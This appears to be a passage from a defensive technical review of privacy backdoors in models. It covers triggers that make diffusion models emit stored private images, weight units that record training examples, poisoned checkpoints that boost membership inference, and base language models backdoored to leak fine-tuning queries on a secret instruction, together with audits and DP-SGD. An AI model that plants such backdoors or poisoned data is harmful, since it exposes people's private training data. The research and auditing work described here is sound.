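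An auditor who suspects this design could skip gradient descent and try the patterns directly. Truong and Le object that UFID and DisDet assume a set of candidate triggers is available in advance, which an auditor seldom has, but patches on a known grid would provide one. If 1,000 of the 25,200 pairs retrieve images, 100 randomly chosen pairs have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one that works. Testing 100 pairs with 16 images each would take 1,600 images, compared with the 50,000 that Gan and colleagues generated to measure FID.

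With three patches per trigger, there are about 1.9 million combinations, and the auditor would need to try about 5,600 at random for a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one trigger. Trying that many is still practical for small images, but the method depends on guessing the grid, the patch size and the strength of the pattern.

#### Judging the images

The uniformity score should still work once the auditor has a planted trigger, because each trigger retrieves one picture. The reconstruction error limits how much the triggered images can differ from one another:

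average of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² ≤ 2 × reconstruction error

If a private image is stored with an error of 0.0117, the average squared difference between triggered images is at most 0.023, compared with about 0.143 for unrelated images. After taking square roots, the triggered images would be at most about 40 per cent as far apart as ordinary ones. This gap is clear, but PureDiffusion's image test requires a fivefold difference, which is certain only for images stored with an error below about 0.003. The auditor also has to score each trigger separately, because images from several planted triggers would show different private pictures and might look as varied as normal output.

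Total variation would probably become much less useful. Elijah relies on shifted noise spoiling a clean model's images, but two small patches may barely disturb them, so those images could be as smooth as the stolen ones. A private photograph may also contain more fine detail than the simple cartoon targets in many tests, which would raise its total variation.

Inspecting the pictures by eye has a similar weakness. If a model generates faces, an auditor would easily spot a pink hat among its outputs, but would detect a stolen face only by noticing that the same face keeps appearing from different noise.

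Ordinary memorisation tests would probably miss the stored images, because they start from normal noise and the backdoor needs its triggers. FineXtract might recover some of the images if the model had also memorised them in the usual way, but that would not reveal the backdoor.

Tests for stored images are more useful after a trigger search has recovered a candidate pattern. A data owner who still has the training set can use a copy-detection network such as SSCD to compare each recurring picture with the training images. If a picture matches a private image and appears reliably with the recovered pattern but not with normal noise, ordinary memorisation is unlikely to explain it. A buyer without the training set can see that a picture recurs but cannot confirm whose it is, so the owner should run this check before releasing the model.

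## Checking a pretrained model or contributed data before training on private images

The attackers in the previous section had access to the private images. An attacker without that access can publish a checkpoint, or contribute to a shared dataset, and wait for someone else to train on private images. Suppose a hospital downloads a checkpoint and fine-tunes it on patient scans. Even if the publisher prepared the weights so that the fine-tuned model leaks its training data, the checkpoint contains none of these scans before fine-tuning, so copy detection and trigger inversion cannot recover them. The auditor has to find out whether the checkpoint would leak more of its future training data than a clean one would, since clean diffusion models also memorise some of their training images.

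### Weights that record training images

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered some units of a pretrained network so that each could store one training example. A unit multiplies its input x by weights w, adds a bias b, and is active only if the result is positive. They set the bias so that only about one example in a thousand activates the unit. When one does, the training step changes w in proportion to x and changes b by the same factor, so:

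Δw / Δb = x

Anyone who has the weights from before and after training can do this division. If the input is (0.2, 0.9) and the step lowers the bias by 0.3, the weights change by −0.06 and −0.27, and dividing both by −0.3 recovers the input. In an ordinary unit, updates from later examples would mix with this one. Feng and Tramèr designed their unit so that the first step usually switches it off, which preserves the example until training ends.

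In tests on a small fully connected network, the vision transformer ViT-B/32 and the language model BERT, the attack recovered dozens of images and sentences. The images from ViT-B/32 were greyscale but recognisable. The victim fine-tuned all the weights in every test, and LoRA was left for later work.

None of these is a diffusion model, and the attack would need changes to work on one. A unit switches off because its large output makes the classifier choose the wrong class, which can't happen in a denoising network because it has no classes. The network also receives noisy images, so a unit would record xₜ, the mixture of image and noise, instead of the original image, though the two are almost identical at the least noisy steps.

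Feng and Tramèr did not test a detector, but their attack had visible side effects. On Caltech 101, a set of object photographs, the ordinary transformer reached 95.0 per cent accuracy after fine-tuning and the altered one reached 82.6 per cent. They suggest that an attacker could hide this loss by starting with a larger model. Some runs also failed because a unit did not switch off, and they excluded those runs from the published results. A victim would presumably notice a failed run and try other settings.

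They also avoided two shortcuts that might reveal the attack: changing the model's architecture, and having the victim freeze some weights or train at a very low learning rate. An auditor should therefore be wary of a checkpoint that comes with unusual code or training instructions.

### Weights that reveal who was in the data

An attacker may only want to know whether a particular record was in the training data. Finding this out is called membership inference, and it can reveal a patient's diagnosis if the dataset is about one disease. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) made membership inference easier by poisoning the starting weights, in a separate paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors*.

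The attacker trains the model to have an unusual loss on a list of records, while training it on ordinary data to preserve its performance. For CLIP, Wen and colleagues raised the loss. Fine-tuning then lowered it sharply for the listed records in the victim's data, which separated them from the rest of the list. For language models, they lowered the loss instead, and it drifted back up for records that the victim did not use.

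The table gives the share of training records that the attacker identified while wrongly identifying 1 per cent of the others.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Clean starting weights | Poisoned starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 5.9% | 16.4% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-Neo, invented personal details | 24.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-Neo, a public set of personal details | 4.9% | 87.4% |
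| ClinicalBERT, invented patients among hospital notes | 2.4% | 93.3% |

Ordinary quality checks would have missed the poisoning. On ImageNet, accuracy after fine-tuning was 74.8 per cent with the poisoned weights and 75.0 per cent with the clean ones. Before fine-tuning, the poisoned ClinicalBERT had a lower validation loss than the original, 1.42 against 5.01, so a hospital choosing by that measure would have picked the poisoned model.

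The attack's success depended strongly on the victim's training method. For the public set of personal details, the attacker identified 32.6 per cent of the records when the victim used LoRA. When the victim used a version of LoRA that stores the base model at 4-bit precision, the share fell to 4.9 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent from clean weights. Both methods gave a somewhat higher validation loss than full fine-tuning.

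Wen and colleagues attacked CLIP as an image classifier. Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder from CLIP, but they did not test any diffusion models or detectors. They consider neural networks too hard to interpret for anyone to verify the weights directly, and ask publishers to provide checksums.

### Fine-tuning that brings out older images

*Shake to Leak* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2024) does concern diffusion models, but the images it extracts come from the pretraining data. The attack generates images of a chosen subject with a pretrained model, fine-tunes the model on them, and then tries to recover the real training images of that subject. Fine-tuning raised the number of training images recovered from almost none to an average of 16.3 per subject with the most effective method, even though one would expect it to make a model forget its older data. If the attacker already had a few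 of the real training images, the average was 46.6. The AUROC for membership inference increased by up to 5.4 percentage points.

Li and colleagues counted an image as recovered if the root-mean-square difference between its pixels and the original's was at most 0.1. The effect appeared with several common fine-tuning methods, including LoRA, DreamBooth and textual inversion. Li and colleagues suggest that a general model is not fully fitted to any narrow subject, so training it on pictures it generated of that subject makes it overfit to what it has already learned.

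This attack works on clean weights, so inspecting the checkpoint for tampering cannot prevent it. It matters to a company that lets customers upload images for fine-tuning, and to anyone who releases a model trained on private data. The company could check whether uploaded images came from its own model, but this would cause false alarms because DreamBooth users routinely add such images to keep the model from drifting. Someone about to release a model could run the attack on it first, but it is unclear how much the attack would reveal about a small private fine-tuning set, since the experiments targeted pretraining images.

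### Stealing fine-tuning data from language models

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, trained base language models to respond to a secret instruction by repeating user queries from their training data. After another developer fine-tuned the model, the same instruction returned queries from that developer's private data. The base model's publisher does not need a list of records or access to the fine-tuned weights for this attack.

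In tests on four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the attack recovered up to 76.3 per cent of 5,000 private queries word for word in a realistic setting. It recovered 94.9 per cent when the attacker knew the first word of every query and how often each occurred. The backdoor did not noticeably lower the models' scores on general tests.

Zhang and colleagues considered whether a developer could find the backdoor by wording the request for the model's training data differently. The table shows the share of private queries they recovered from Qwen2.5-7B in a smaller test.

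| Model | Secret instruction | Auditor's paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9.1% | 4.6% |
| Backdoor with a natural instruction | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| Backdoor with a meaningless string | 35.9% | 6.2% |

The paraphrase exposed the first backdoor but hardly distinguished the second from a clean model. The clean model's "secret instruction" was the natural one, which it had never been trained to follow. Longer fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor either. The average match between the model's answers and the private queries rose from 10.5 per cent after one pass through the data to 62.9 per cent after ten.

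### Poisoned contributions

An attacker who cannot tamper with the base model may still be able to contribute data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) added a few conversations to the fine-tuning data in which a user asks for a question on some topic and the model replies with one. Training on these conversations made the model more likely to answer such requests with questions that other people had contributed.

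Adding 50 poisoned examples to about 5,000 honest ones helped the attack recover more of other people's questions almost word for word. The share recovered rose from 2.4 to 8.8 per cent for one model and from 1.9 to 5.9 per cent for another. Most of the data stayed private, but the attacker only had to contribute examples and read the finished model's answers.

Furukawa and Oprea then tried four filters on a set with 100 poisoned examples. The best result came from an anomaly detector called CVDD, applied to the responses alone, which had an F1 score of 0.378. It found 38.8 per cent of the poisoned examples, and 36.9 per cent of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Most of the other combinations of filter and text found almost no poisoned examples. Like the image filters in the section on training data, these filters look for unusual content, but the poisoned questions were ordinary and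 on the right subject.

Simply counting repeated instructions might have worked better than the filters. Judging by the scores for the instructions alone, the 100 poisoned examples used only about five different instructions. The researchers removed duplicates before running the filters, which would have hidden this repetition. However, an attacker could easily evade such a count by varying the wording.

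When Furukawa and Oprea ran Zhang and colleagues' attack, it recovered at most 4.5 per cent of the questions, and on some models it did worse than fine-tuning with no attack. They used different data, trained for three passes instead of five, and drew fewer answers from each model. Since the backdoor leaks more after longer training, these choices could explain much of the gap. The 76.3 per cent figure therefore shows what the attack can do under favourable conditions, and other fine-tuning runs may leak far less.

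Developers of language models can reduce this leakage by computing the loss only on the model's responses, which makes the model less likely to memorise the users' questions. This helped in Furukawa and Oprea's tests, although poisoning still increased leakage in most cases. Developers of diffusion models have no equivalent option, because the loss measures how well the model denoises the private images themselves.

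### Comparing the file with the original

The simplest check is to compute the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the one the original publisher provides. A match rules out tampering by whoever re-uploaded the file.

A hash mismatch is weaker evidence, because saving the same weights in another format also changes the hash. If the hashes differ, the auditor can load both files and subtract one set of weights from the other. Feng and Tramèr kept only 8 of the vision transformer's 12 blocks and moved them to new positions to make room for their altered units, so a comparison with the published model would have shown large changes throughout. Wen and colleagues poisoned their model with a short fine-tune, which would be harder to distinguish from legitimate training.

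An owner who has a clean base model can avoid the problem by training that instead, unless they need something only the suspect checkpoint has, such as earlier training on medical images. Neither a hash nor a clean copy helps if the original publisher is the attacker, as in Zhang and colleagues' scenario.

### Looking for odd units and losses

The units that Feng and Tramèr altered are almost never active, and in the small network the weights that followed them were unusually large, between 500 and 1,000. An auditor could run public images through the model and record how often each unit is active. If a unit is active for one image in a thousand, about 3,000 images give a 95 per cent chance of activating it at least once. Clean networks also have units that are seldom active, so the auditor would have to look for units that are both rarely active and followed by large weights, and compare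 the results with a clean model.

The owner can check more directly after training and before release. They have both sets of weights and the private images, so they can compute Δw/Δb for every unit and see whether any result resembles all or part of a private image. The ratio is exact only for plain gradient descent, which Feng and Tramèr used. Adam, a common training method for diffusion models, scales each weight's change separately, which would distort the stored image and make both the theft and the check less reliable.

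Wen and colleagues' poisoning should show up in the losses before any private training takes place. For each private image, the owner can add the same noise for the suspect model and a clean reference, and compute the average difference in loss over many steps t and noise draws ε:

dᵢ = average of ‖ε − ε̂_suspect(xₜ, t)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂_clean(xₜ, t)‖²

A group of images whose loss is far above or below that of the rest may be on the attacker's list. The owner should also measure the loss on public images of the same kind, in case the poisoning has shifted it on all the private ones. Training on similar images without poisoning could also lower the loss, so a low loss is harder to interpret than a high one.

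These checks don't change the model, so they don't reduce image quality. None of the five studies tested them on diffusion models or any other kind of model.

### Training on planted images

The auditor can measure leakage directly, without looking for a particular mechanism. They take harmless images that resemble the private ones, choose half at random, and fine-tune a copy of the suspect checkpoint on that half. They then try to identify or recover the images it trained on, and repeat the procedure with a clean base model. If the suspect checkpoint leaks much more than the clean one, they should not train it on private data.

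Wen and colleagues used planted records of this kind to measure their attack on language models. They added 1,000 sets of personal details to the fine-tuning text, ten copies of each, and poisoned the starting weights to target only half of the sets. They identified 87.4 per cent of the targeted records that the victim had trained on and 66.4 per cent of the untargeted ones when the starting weights were poisoned, compared with 4.9 per cent when they were clean. An auditor who does not know which records the attacker has chosen may therefore still see the extra leakage in similar ones.

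The test needs enough images to show a difference. A false positive rate of 1 per cent requires at least 99 held-out images. With 200 planted images, at the rates in the table's weakest result, for CIFAR-10, the test would identify about 5 if training started from a clean model and about 26 if it started from a poisoned one. That difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

A negative result is less informative, because the test measures leakage only through the methods that the auditor tries. Zhang and colleagues' meaningless string would leave planted queries almost as well hidden as in a clean model. Feng and Tramèr also describe a unit that responds to a single chosen record, and planted images would not activate it. Their image-recording units are easier to expose, because they store whatever activates them. If a tenth of the training images are planted and the units record 30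 images at random, the chance that at least one is a planted image is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%

The auditor could test contributed data the same way, by training once with a contributor's images and once without them, then comparing how much the planted images leak. For a diffusion model, the attacks should include the membership and extraction methods in *Shake to Leak*, run before and after fine-tuning the model on its own outputs.

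The auditor can discard the test models afterwards, so the only drawback is the extra computation. None of the five studies planted images in a diffusion model's fine-tuning data, so the auditor would have to run trials to find out how many images are needed and how much two clean checkpoints normally differ.

### Training with differential privacy

The other checks try to recognise a bad checkpoint or contribution. Differential privacy limits what training can reveal about any one example, even if the starting weights are malicious. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total at every step. Its guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one example. For any set S of possible trained models:

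P(model from D is in S) ≤ eᵋ · P(model from D′ is in S) + δ

The number δ is very small, and a lower ε gives stronger privacy. For membership inference, it follows that:

share of members identified ≤ eᵋ · false positive rate + δ

At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, an attacker can identify at most about 2.7 per cent of members if ε is 1 and about 20 per cent if ε is 3. If ε is 8, the formula gives no useful limit at that rate.

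Developers have often accepted high values of ε because they believed real attacks reveal much less than the formula allows. Feng and Tramèr show that this is unsafe when the starting weights come from an untrusted source. They altered a small image classifier so that only one chosen example would affect certain weights. Someone who could only query the fine-tuned model could then learn almost as much about that example as the guarantee permits. They calculated leakage equivalent to 64 to 73 per cent of the stated ε, assuming that the example's gradient fell entirely on the altered weights.

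The guarantee also applies to each image, not to each person. If a patient has ten scans in the dataset, an ε of 1 per image becomes an ε of 10 for the patient. An owner should therefore set the per-image ε based on the person with the most images, and assume that an attacker can learn as much as the guarantee allows.

Privacy can be expensive. Zhang and colleagues used DP-SGD to fine-tune a backdoored Llama model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems.

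| Training | Accuracy on new problems | Average match with private queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.0% | 50.9% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 4 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 16 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 100 | 4.6% | 1.3% |

The noise stopped nearly all of the theft but also removed most of the model's accuracy, and training needed about 1.5 times as much memory and time. Even an ε of 100, which gives almost no formal privacy guarantee, stopped this particular attack. A high ε may therefore block known attacks with less loss of accuracy, but it offers little protection against a stronger attack.

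These figures do not measure how much image quality a diffusion model would lose with DP-SGD. Li and colleagues mention earlier work on private fine-tuning for generative models, but none of the five studies measured FID with and without DP-SGD. The closest evidence is from the DataStealing experiments, where limiting the size of each client's update made the generated images much worse. Those experiments limited whole updates and added no noise, so DP-SGD could do better or worse. An owner can test this by fine-tuning on the planted images at several values of ε and recording FID and leakage for each.
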